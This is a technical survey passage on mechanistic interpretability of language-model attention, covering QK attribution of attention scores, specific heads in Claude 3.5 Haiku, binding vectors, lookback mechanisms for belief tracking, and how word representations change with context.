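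*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what this misses. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph contains a strong link from the first "Sally" to the output "Sally". This means that the model produced "Sally" because some heads attended to the first "Sally", but it doesn't explain why they attended there.

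Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse. The prompt contains the letters of all the options, and a copying head would reproduce whichever one it attended to. The model's answer therefore depends on which option its heads attend to, and a frozen attention pattern shows only the result of that selection. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues call the formation of attention patterns the core remaining problem in their study of attention.

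### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues address the problem with QK attribution, which divides an attention score among pairs of features. They first use a sparse autoencoder to write each representation as a sum:

xᵢ = cᵢ₁f₁ + cᵢ₂f₂ + … + b + eᵢ

Here f₁, f₂ and so on are the feature directions, and cᵢ₁ is the activation of feature 1 at position i. The bias b is the same at every position, and eᵢ is the part of the representation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The attention score xᵢW_QKxⱼᵀ/√d is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each of the two representations when the other one stays the same. Substituting the sum for both of them therefore gives one term for every pair of parts. Feature p at the query position and feature r at the key position contribute

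cᵢₚ × cⱼᵣ × (fₚW_QKfᵣᵀ/√d)

Training fixes the factor in brackets, and the text determines the two activations. For example, suppose features 1 and 2 are active at the query position, with activations 2 and 1, and features 3 and 4 are active at the key position, with activations 3 and 1.

| Pair | Fixed factor | Product of activations | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
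| 1 and 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The score of 2 includes two larger contributions that cancel. In a text where feature 2 is missing from the query position, the score is 3, even though the fixed factors are the same.

A key feature paired with the query-side bias raises the score whatever the current token is. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) separates out a similar term, using the average query, to show which tokens a head favours regardless of the query. A query feature paired with the key-side bias adds the same amount to every position's score, so it doesn't change the attention pattern.

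If 100 features are active at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, and the method is useful only if a few of them dominate. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* reports that the fixed factors in the head it examined were quite sparse, with one pair far stronger than any other. Friedman and colleagues had earlier searched a table of such factors for rules that hold across many texts. QK attribution has an easier task because it explains one score in one text, where the activations are already known.

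To use these explanations in a graph, Kamath and colleagues also need to know which heads created each link. A head's share of a link from feature s to feature t in the next layer is the product of the two activations, the attention weight and fₛW_OVfₜᵀ. They use features from the residual stream at every layer, so that each link passes through at most one head at a time. If a link could span many layers, the number of possible paths through successive heads would grow exponentially. The drawback is that contributions passing through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

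### Three decisions in Claude 3.5 Haiku

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt" had high scores because the keys contained features for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested the effect of the aunt-and-uncle features by removing them at "Sally" from the QK circuits of the important heads. This left the values unchanged, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead.

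Those features reach "Sally" through earlier heads that attend from "Sally" to the first "Aunt". Their attention scores come mainly from query features for first names and key features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." The circuit has the same two stages as induction on random tokens, but both stages use categories that the model learned in training. Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of position, which would probably matter if the text contained several names with titles.

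A head can use an exact match and the match by category at the same time. In a longer prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", which ends with "Aunt Mary", the query features for "Mary" interact with key features for "the token after Mary". Separately, the features for names of aunts and uncles interact with each other. The two groups interact little, so two different reasons for attending to "Sue" add up in one score. The standard test for induction heads, which uses random tokens, would reveal only the exact match.

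The multiple-choice prompt asked in which year the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The heads that led to the answer "B" responded to a "correct answer" feature on the key side. Part of their score came from the query-side bias, so they tend to attend to correct answers in any context. A query feature that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question added to this tendency. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the key-side feature at option B and strengthened it at A or C, the model's answers changed accordingly.

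This leaves the question of how the "correct answer" feature became active at 1945. The feature receives input from features for the year 1945 and for the end of the war, but the error terms here are so large that Kamath and colleagues could not trace what had moved between the tokens. Their account explains how the model selects an option it has marked as correct, but not how it recognises the right year.

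The third prompt was a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found one group of heads, which they call concordance heads, that attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted together, and another group, which they call discordance heads, that did so when they did not. A "yellow" feature in the query and a "banana" feature in the key raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads. A "red" feature in the query had the opposite effects. The researchers had expected the model to retrieve the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

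In this example, the answer depends on which heads process the features at "banana". The features that fed into the result were fairly similar for both colours, but they passed through different heads, whose OV circuits turned them into signs of a plausible or an implausible statement. A graph with frozen attention patterns that adds up the contributions of all heads cannot show which heads were involved.

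To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. As one possible explanation, they suggest that a statement may have to pass several checks to count as correct, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

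The same heads distinguished the correct sum 18 + 5 = 23 from the incorrect 18 + 6 = 23. Again, the model showed no clear sign of calculating the answer first. The query at "23" contained a feature for numbers that increase in steps of 5, which matched the 5 but not the 6. So a model may be able to recognise a correct answer by a method that could not have produced it.

All three explanations are supported by interventions as well as attributions, which makes them much more convincing than explanations that only highlight words. But they cover only a few prompts in one model, and researchers chose and labelled the important features by hand.

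### The same heads on ordinary text

What a head does on one chosen prompt may be a small part of what it does on other text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (*HeadVis*, 2026) therefore built a tool that shows where a head attends across a large sample of text and applies QK attribution to any pair of tokens. They tried it on several heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

One attention head performs induction on rhymes. In a poem with a line ending in "dream", this head attends from "gleam" at the end of a later line to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" has not occurred before, so the QK circuit, the only inexact part of the head, matches similar sounds instead of identical tokens. The main query feature is active for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key feature is active for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then raises the probability of a line break, just as an ordinary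 induction head would copy the token it attends to.

Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, words with opposite meanings, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first items of two lists. Induction heads in early layers often required the same token, whereas those in middle layers were more likely to match by sound, meaning or structure. This supports Olsson and colleagues' suggestion that some induction heads match similar tokens. Researchers who count only exact repetitions will miss such heads.

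One head in an early layer has three unrelated behaviours. Earlier work studied it because it attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps to measure the width of a line. On ordinary text, it also attends from the second part of a long word to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". In years, which the model reads as two tokens, it attends from the second token to the first, as from "776" to "1" in "1776". The query vectors for the three behaviours form separate clusters, as do the key vectors and the outputs, which suggests that the behaviours are also distinct inside the head.

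When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Both the attention patterns and the attributions had suggested that it covered every year from 1000 to 1999. So an attribution can correctly explain each example without revealing the rule that connects them.

Luger and colleagues also returned to a head from the multiple-choice study. None of the texts on which it was most active contained a multiple-choice question. In the examples they examined, the head's keys contained some feature marking content as relevant, and its queries contained a feature indicating that the model was about to produce such content. The marked content could be an option in a test, the sentiment of a review or the next speaker in a dialogue. These key features point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix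 maps them close together. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single general behaviour, although they could not describe it precisely enough to test it on all their data. The name "answer selection" accurately describes only what the head does on one kind of prompt.

### A head that attends to the foreign city

The last head that Luger and colleagues studied attends mostly between names of places and people, and its pattern at first made little sense. It attended from "Madrid" to the footballer Messi rather than to Modrić, although only Modrić had played for Real Madrid. It also attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

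To test this systematically, they generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed that all of them were in a certain country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to each of the other four. If the head's attention didn't depend on which country each city was in, this would happen about 20% of the time.

They then subtracted the average of each group from the query vectors for countries and the key vectors for cities, and compared them using cosine similarity. This is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had an average similarity of +0.17. Multiplying by the head's query and key matrices changed this to −0.47. A country's query and the keys of cities in other countries had an average similarity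 of +0.01.

The head therefore lowers the scores of a country's own cities and leaves the others roughly as they were, which shifts attention to the foreign cities. Suppose that four domestic cities have scores of −2 and one foreign city has a score of 0. If no other tokens get attention, the foreign city gets 1/(1 + 4 × 0.135) = 0.65 of it, and each domestic city gets 0.09.

This can work for a list of cities that never appeared in training, because the model has learned the connection between cities and countries. The small positive similarity in the residual stream suggests that earlier parts of the model supply some of this knowledge. The QK circuit adds a fixed rule that turns the connection into a low score. The head makes the comparison anew for each list, and the result depends on which cities are present. The heads that responded to "banana" and "yellow" combine stored knowledge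 with the current text in much the same way. An attention pattern can therefore change with every input and still depend heavily on what training has stored in the weights.

The effect was harder to recognise in ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attended to an unrelated word, "a", with a weight of 0.87. In the QK attribution, the strongest pair was an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and copied Zambian features to the position of "a", an instance of K-composition. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

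That test supports the explanation, but the gap between 0.87 and 0.27 shows that something specific to Ivory Coast also mattered. Some of the head's other examples did not concern places, and some showed attention between places in the same region. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated part of what this head does with places.

### Finding a feature without an autoencoder

QK attribution can only use features that an autoencoder has found. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, by Andrew Lee and colleagues, starts from a property that the researcher has chosen, such as whether an item belongs to the category in the query. The researcher collects many pairs of queries and keys where the property matches, and many where it does not but everything else is comparable. For each pair, the method computes the outer product qᵀk. It averages these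 matrices separately for matches and mismatches and subtracts one average from the other:

ΔC = average of qᵀk for matches − average of qᵀk for mismatches

Anything that contributes equally to both averages cancels in ΔC. For example, suppose the first entry of each vector is +1 or −1 and encodes a category, while the second is +1 or −1 at random. The product of the two first entries averages 1 for matches, where they agree, and −1 for mismatches, where they differ. Every product that involves a second entry averages 0. ΔC is therefore [2, 0; 0, 0], which shows that the first entry carries the category.

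In a real head, a property can be encoded in any combination of query and key entries. Singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of directions ordered by strength, finds the query and key directions that encode the property. The number of strong pairs indicates how many dimensions the property takes up.

Lee and colleagues first trained small attention heads on artificial data with two known properties. When a head had enough dimensions to represent both properties, the method recovered the correct number for each. When the head had too few, it stored the properties in overlapping directions, and the method could not separate them.

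Lee and colleagues then looked at heads in Llama-3.1-8B that attend to the members of a category, for example to the fruits in a mixed list when the prompt asks for a fruit. Each of five categories took up a single dimension. The researchers swapped these five dimensions between the keys of two items, such as a fruit and an animal, and left most of the rest of each key unchanged. Much of the attention moved from one item to the other, far more than when they swapped five random dimensions. Some attention stayed, which suggests that these heads also use properties outside the five categories. The same method separates two ways of linking an object to its container.

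Because a score is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues can also calculate how much of it comes from the directions they have found and how much remains unexplained. This is an advantage over methods that report only the most recognisable features. The main limitation is that researchers must know in advance what to look for. They could easily miss a head that attends to cities outside a country if they didn't think to compare matching and non-matching cities.

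### Competition, errors and backup heads

Because scores compete in the softmax, fully explaining one score may not explain the attention weight. For example, the interaction between the foreign city's key and the country's query is close to zero, and the other four cities cause the foreign city's high weight. QK attribution can calculate those cities' scores too, but Kamath and colleagues say that a person has to find the important negative effects by inspection. Luger and colleagues also studied one pair of tokens at a time, and they note that this would miss a head that attends to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise.

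In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) account for the competition between positions by measuring effects on the attention weight itself. They split the output of each earlier component along the singular directions of W_QK and call each part a signal. Their method removes the most influential signals one by one, recalculating the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. It needs only one run of the model and no autoencoder.

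They applied it to the task of choosing the name that has not been repeated, and found that one of GPT-2 small's name-mover heads attends to the correct name for different reasons depending on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name-mover head responds to that mark. If the correct name comes first in the pair, the head relies on more general signs of parallel structure. The circuit described by Wang and colleagues has the same heads in both cases, so a list of heads does not fully specify how a model performs a task.

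These descriptions are less certain than the signals. A language model wrote them, and a language model also judged whether they fitted new examples. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a meaningful description, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The method also stops at MLP layers, because it cannot trace what caused them to produce a signal.

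Autoencoders have a different gap, the error term eᵢ. Its contributions to a score are easy to calculate but can't be interpreted. The explanation loses little if they are small, but in the multiple-choice case they hid the step in which the model connected the question with the year.

Heads can also compensate for one another. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on 3 to 10% of all heads to remove the repetition. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed fewer than half as many. This suggests that later heads normally change where they attend when earlier ones fail, like the backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small.

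### One behaviour across several heads

These methods all explain the scores of individual heads, but a behaviour may be spread across several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits the parameter matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into rank-one parts. An attention score is then a sum over pairs of query and key parts, with the same algebra as QK attribution. In one layer, a head gave about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and most of the other heads also favoured recent tokens. A single pair of parts, active at almost every token, accounted for this tendency across the layer. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had favoured them.

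That query part also interacts with a key part that is active mainly at punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which directs attention to the last boundary in the text, at different distances in different heads. The head that favours the previous token therefore combines several behaviours, most of which it shares with neighbouring heads. The heads seem to read mostly different information from the positions they attend to, although the evidence for this is weak. Sharing a pattern would let the layer move more information from one position than a single head can carry.

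Jermyn and colleagues found signs of the same thing in an 18-layer model. They trained a replacement for an attention layer in which each feature could combine the patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They describe these results as preliminary.

Luger and colleagues nevertheless say they know of no confirmed example of a behaviour in a real language model that makes sense only when several heads are considered together. The findings are compatible, because attention to the previous token is already easy to recognise in one head. They do show that the patterns of several heads can share a cause, and that explaining each head separately would count that cause several times.

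## How does a model keep track of which property belongs to which thing?

The text "The apple is in box F, the key is in box Q. Box Q contains the" should continue with "key". The pairing is arbitrary, so the model has to link each object to its box as it reads and keep the links until it needs them. Researchers call this binding. An induction head cannot distinguish between the two objects, because at the final "the" it would favour whatever followed an earlier "the", regardless of which box the last sentence names.

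The causal mask makes the task harder. "Key" comes before "Q", so the representation of "key" cannot contain the letter of its box. The model must connect the two in some other way.

### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model adds matching labels to the two members of a pair. In the example, the representations would be

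apple: f(apple) + b₁, and F: g(F) + c₁

key: f(key) + b₂, and Q: g(Q) + c₂

Here f and g give the content of the words. The binding vectors b₁ and c₁ belong to the first pair, whatever words it contains, and b₂ and c₂ belong to the second. To answer a question about Q, the model retrieves the object whose binding vector is paired with c₂. The vectors b₂ and c₂ need not be equal, because a QK circuit can match two different directions.

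If this is right, exchanging the binding vectors b₁ and b₂ should change the answer from "key" to "apple". Researchers can't measure either vector separately, but they can easily estimate the difference between them. Feng and Steinhardt ran the model on 500 texts with random words and subtracted the average representation of the first item from that of the second. The contents of the words average out, which leaves b₂ − b₁. Adding this difference to the representation of "apple" and subtracting it from that of "key" exchanges the binding vectors without changing the words.

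In the main test, a prompt might contain "Alice lives in the capital city of France", a similar sentence about Bob and Thailand, and a question about where one of them lives. The table gives LLaMA-30b's accuracy, measured against the original pairing.

| Change to the representations | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' binding vectors | 0% | 3% |
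| Exchange the people's binding vectors | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Exchange both, using random vectors of the same length | 97% | 100% |

Either exchange alone reversed nearly all the answers, and the two together restored them. The random vectors had no effect, so the reversal did not come from general damage to the representations. However, the accuracy measure is lenient because it compares only the two answers that appear in the text, after correcting for any general preference for the first or the second.

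These questions also need a stored fact, because the model has to answer "Paris" when the text says only "France". Exchanging the binding vectors therefore changed which country's capital the model retrieved from its weights. Feng and Steinhardt found the same pattern in LLaMA-65b on questions with one more step of reasoning. Accuracy fell from 73–79% to 24–28% after one exchange and returned to 71–77% after both.

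The proposal also predicts that a binding vector can work with any word, so a representation from one text should fit into the same slot of another. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt copied the representation of a country from one text into another, where it replaced the country in the corresponding sentence. The model then treated the new country as the home of the person already in that text. This would not have happened if the country's representation had contained the name of the person from its original text.

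Moving a representation should also not change which other representation it is paired with. Because rotary position embedding acts only on queries and keys, researchers can change a representation's apparent position without changing its content. Swapping the apparent positions of the two people had almost no effect on the answers. Swapping those of the countries had a small effect, but it favoured the country with the later apparent position, regardless of the question.

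This second test moved representations that the model had already formed, so it shows only that retrieval does not depend on the words' positions at that stage. The binding vectors could still encode "first" and "second".

Many combinations of known binding vectors also work as binding vectors, but not every vector does. LLaMA-13b answered well when the vectors for two pairs were far apart, but its accuracy fell to chance when they were close together. Binding vectors from one task also worked in another. On the capitals task with three pairs, where chance is 33%, accuracy was 88% with the task's own vectors, 80% with vectors from sentences about favourite foods, and 71% with vectors from sentences about coloured shapes. The exchanges worked in all sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models, and worked better in the larger ones.

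A 13-billion-parameter model called Tulu was the one exception. Its prompt listed options, such as "A: Negative", before the question. Replacing the representations of the last piece of the word "Negative" and the space after it was enough to change which letter the model gave. Those representations must therefore have contained the letter, so no shared label was needed.

### The lookback mechanism

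Binding vectors describe what the model stores with each word. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B-Instruct later finds the right information, following the process through the model's layers. The paper calls the basic operation a lookback. The model makes two copies of a marker, one at the position that holds the information and one at the position where it will be used. A later attention head matches the two copies and moves the information to the second position.

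The markers in their account are ordering IDs, which record whether a word is the first or second of its kind. The steps for the boxes would be as follows.

1. The model marks "apple" as the first object, "F" as the first box, "key" as the second object and "Q" as the second box.
2. An attention head copies the marker "second object" from "key" to the "Q" that follows it. This position now holds two markers, "second box" and "second object".
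3. When "Q" occurs again in the last sentence, the model copies the marker "second box" to it, and from there to the final "the".
4. A head at "the" matches this copy with the one at the first "Q" and retrieves the other marker stored there, "second object".
5. A head in a later layer matches "second object" with the marker at "key" and retrieves the word itself.

The fourth step is a binding lookback, and the fifth is an answer lookback. The query in the fourth step comes from a marker that other heads have brought to the current token, "the", whereas an induction head's query comes from the current token itself.

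Prakash and colleagues tested the account on short stories. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what one character believes a container holds, and the model should answer "unknown" if that character could not have seen it being filled. In these stories the answer is the last word of its group, so both lookbacks lead to the same token. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories for which the model answered correctly.

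In the most telling experiment, Prakash and colleagues reversed the order of the story, so that Carla comes first and her cup contains tea. The correct answer to the question about her cup is "coffee" in the original story and "tea" in the reversed one. They took the representation of the final token from the reversed story and inserted it into the run on the original. If they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the representation contained the answer. If they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The account predicts this result, because at that stage the representation means only "the first drink", which is beer in the original story.

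Another experiment tested whether there are two copies of each marker. The researchers replaced the representations of the people and containers with those from a reversed story, which swaps the markers "first" and "second". The answer mostly stayed the same, as expected, because the copies at both ends of the lookback changed together and still matched. When the researchers repeated the replacement but held the representations of the drinks constant, only one copy changed, and the model gave the other drink.

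Together, the experiments give this timetable for the model's 80 layers.

| Layers | Position | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | People and containers in the story | Their order markers |
| 33–38 | Drinks in the story | Copies of those markers, and the drink's own marker |
| 34–52 | Final token | The order marker of the correct drink |
| From 56 | Final token | The correct drink |

A further lookback operates when the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so that he should know about the coffee. Prakash and colleagues took a story in which he could not see her and inserted representations from one in which he could. Replacing the representations of the visibility sentence was enough to change the model's answer in layers 10 to 23, and replacing those of the question was enough after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, both had to be replaced. A lookback explains why, since changing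 only one copy of a marker leaves it without a match. The researchers could not establish what information this lookback retrieves, though they think it is the order marker of the observed person.

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct gave similar results. In a preliminary test on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, the 70-billion-parameter model again appeared to use order markers, but it stored them in different directions of the residual stream. This limits how far the transfer of binding vectors between simple tasks can generalise. The experiments used only questions the model answered correctly, so they explain its successes better than its errors.

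### Three ways to find the partner

Order markers work well for two pairs, but a list may contain twenty. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They distinguish three signals that a model could use to complete "Box Q contains the" with "key".

The order signal points to the second pair. The paired-word signal, which they call lexical, points to whatever belongs with "Q". The direct pointer, which they call reflexive, points to the word "key" itself. In an ordinary text all three lead to the same answer, so the researchers constructed pairs of texts that separate them. With boxes, such a pair could be:

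- First text: "The apple is in box F, the key is in box Q, the coin is in box M, the ring is in box T. Box T contains the"
- Second text: "The coin is in box F, the key is in box M, the apple is in box Q, the ring is in box T. Box Q contains the"

Researchers insert the final token's representation from the second text into the model's run on the first text, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer shows which signal the model used.

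| Signal in the inserted representation | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| Order: the third pair | coin |
| Paired word: whatever belongs with Q | key |
| Direct pointer: the word "apple" | apple |
| No effect | ring |

The direct pointer needs an extra check, because the inserted representation might already contain the answer "apple". Gur-Arieh and colleagues used second texts whose answer did not occur in the first text. The smallest Gemma model did not give that answer at the chosen layer, but it did one layer later. The earlier representation thus contained a pointer whose target was missing from the first text, while the later one contained the word itself.

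The causal mask makes this kind of pointer useful. In "the key is in box Q", "key" comes before "Q", so its representation cannot contain "Q", and a head cannot find "key" by searching for the object that goes with Q. The representation of "Q" can contain a pointer back to "key", but the model has to fetch that pointer before it can use it. To complete "The key is in box", the model doesn't need a pointer. The representation of "Q" can contain a copy of "key", so a head can find "Q" directly by matching "key" to that copy.

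Blocking attention confirmed the difference. For questions about what a box contained, Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the box letter in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%. For questions about where an object was, they blocked attention at all layers from the object in the question to every object and box in the list. Accuracy was still 90%, apparently because the object's own name was enough to start the search.

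How much the model relies on each signal depends mainly on where the pair appears in the list. With 20 groups, the order signal dominated at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There, the model relied on the direct pointer if the answer came first in its group, on the paired word if it came last, and on both if it came between two other items. The order signal became less precise in the middle but did not disappear, and many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the one it indicated.

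As the researchers increased the number of groups from 3 to 20, order became steadily less reliable in the middle of the list. Longer lists also contain more tokens, so the researchers added filler sentences to the short lists until all the texts were equally long. The pattern hardly changed, so the number of groups was the main cause.

### How well does the mixture predict the answers?

To find out whether the three signals are sufficient, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a small formula for the model's preferences. If the order signal indicates group p, the paired word group l and the direct pointer group r, the logit for the answer in group i is

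w_order × N(i; p, σₚ²) + w_word (only if i = l) + w_pointer (only if i = r)

N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σₚ can vary with the place in the list. Each of the other two terms favours a single group, with a weight that depends on that group's place in the list. The researchers fitted the widths and weights to the results of their interventions on the smallest Gemma model, then used them to predict the results for combinations of p, l and r that they had left out of the fitting.

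The scores below measure how similar the predicted and actual probabilities are, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The task was about musicians, and each group consisted of a person, a style and an instrument.

| Signals in the formula | Answer first in group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without paired word | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
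| Without direct pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without order | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Order only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Order only, exactly one group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula scores 0.95, and the fairer comparison is with order plus a bell curve, which averages 0.76. The other two signals therefore make a large difference, especially when the answer comes first or last in its group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the contrast with order alone, which scores 0.44, but this exaggerates the full formula's advantage because that version puts all its probability on one group and does worse than an even guess.

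The score of 0.95 measures how well the formula fits probabilities averaged over 150 texts for each combination, considering only the candidate answers in the list. It doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. Within those limits the fit is very good, and a similar formula for Qwen2.5-7B scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on two tasks.

### Would order of mention be enough?

The model might simply count, find that Q is the second box, and answer with the second object, without ever linking "key" with "Q". Much of the evidence from short texts fits this explanation. Feng and Steinhardt found that binding vectors transfer between tasks, but vectors that mean "first", "second" and "third" would transfer too, and their position test doesn't rule these out. The answer "beer" in the reversed story is direct evidence that the model uses order, since a signal based on Carla and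 her cup would have kept the answer "coffee".

But in a list of two pairs, each pair is either first or last, where the order signal is strongest, so these experiments could hardly have revealed its weakness. With 20 groups, a model relying on order alone would often pick a neighbouring group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed this with second texts in which the paired word or the direct pointer referred to something absent from the first text. The model then fell back on order, and its answers scattered around the correct place. Without interventions, it answered 98% of questions correctly in one of their tests on boxes, so it must normally have more precise information.

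Experiments on single attention heads support the same conclusion. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* used lists of nine objects and boxes, and found that the queries and keys of the same heads have separate directions for order and for the paired word. Swapping either the order part or the paired-word part between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

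Order alone therefore explains lists of two or three pairs well but the middle of long lists poorly. Even where order is enough, the model has to compute from the text which object is second.

### Where binding fails

Because the order signal is imprecise, the model may return the contents of a neighbouring box, most likely when the other signals are weak. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups until the text was about 10,000 tokens longer. The paired-word signal weakened, and the order signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest that this could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts. This would differ from the problem in which retrieval heads identify the right place but give it too little attention, because here the signal itself indicates the wrong place.

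In the same study, a simple classifier could easily tell from an item's internal representation whether it belonged to the first or last group, but the representations of the middle groups overlapped, and the overlap grew with the length of the list. This overlap explains why neighbours are hard to separate, and it fits the earlier finding that LLaMA-13b confused two pairs when their binding vectors were close together.

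Tracking beliefs is harder than tracking boxes, even with only two people. Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models, and only the three they went on to study scored above 80% both with and without sentences about who could see whom. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 92% with these sentences and 95% without them, while Gemma-3-27B scored 39% and 53%. The low scores reflect more than binding errors, because a model could link every drink to its container and still fail to answer "unknown" when it should.

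The three best models still solved the task with three people, three containers and three drinks if nobody could see anyone else, but none solved it consistently once the story said who could see whom. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the only one the researchers examined further, the binding and answer lookbacks still worked for the simpler version. The failure therefore seems to lie in combining the links with information about visibility, although no intervention has tested this.

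Larger models do better on some of these problems. Exchanging binding vectors had more reliable effects in larger models, and the order signal was stronger in the larger Qwen models. But Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, despite its size, also failed on the three-person stories. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and it is unclear whether the leading models of 2026 still make the same errors.

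## What happens to internal representations as the context builds up?

Binding vectors are one kind of information that a word's representation picks up from the surrounding text. A simpler case is a word with two meanings. In "the river flooded the bank" and "the robber entered the bank", "bank" is the fifth word. If every word is one token, GPT-2 starts with the same vector for "bank" in both sentences, which is the sum of the word's embedding and the vector for the fifth position. The first attention layer then adds values from "river" and "flooded" in one sentence and from "robber" and "entered" in the other, so the two vectors differ from then on.

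In "the bank of the river", the causal mask keeps "river" out of the representation of "bank", so the model has to combine the two words at a later position.

### How much a word's vector depends on its context

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how much a word's vectors vary with context in GPT-2, BERT and the recurrent language model ELMo. For each word that occurred in at least five different contexts, the study calculated the word's self-similarity in each layer, which is the average cosine similarity between its vectors in every pair of contexts. Self-similarity is 1 if the context makes no difference.

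Raw self-similarity can mislead because the vectors of unrelated words also point in similar directions. In GPT-2, randomly chosen words had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. A self-similarity of 0.95 would mean that context has little effect if random words average 0, but a large effect if they average 0.99. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words in the same layer from each self-similarity score.

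The corrected self-similarity fell from lower to higher layers in all three models, and GPT-2's vectors depended most on context. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest values, although their meanings hardly vary, so the models were doing more than choosing between a word's dictionary senses. Attention heads can also copy information from one position to another. In the passage about Zambia that Luger and colleagues studied, an earlier head had copied Zambian features to the position of the word "a".

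The correction creates a problem of its own by lowering the maximum possible self-similarity. Uncorrected self-similarity can't exceed 1, so the corrected value can't exceed about 0.4 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and must be close to zero in the last layer, whatever the context. Part of the decline across layers may come from this ceiling. The same problem affects Ethayarajh's result that, after correction, a single fixed direction explains less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors. The vectors do differ between contexts, but these figures are a poor guide to how much.

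Newer studies vary the amount of context as well as its content. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) inserts short test sequences either near the start of a text or near the end of a context of up to 1,024 tokens, which lets researchers compare how a model represents similar material before and after processing a long text.

### Familiar words on an invented grid

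Park, Lee and colleagues ("In-Context Learning of Representations", *ICLR* 2025) used a long context to give familiar words a new role. They arranged 16 common words at random on a four-by-four grid and generated a text by moving at random from word to neighbouring word, which gave sequences like "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". Llama-3.1-8B was given this text and had to predict the next word. Any neighbour of the current word was correct, and the model could not have learned from its training data which words were neighbours.

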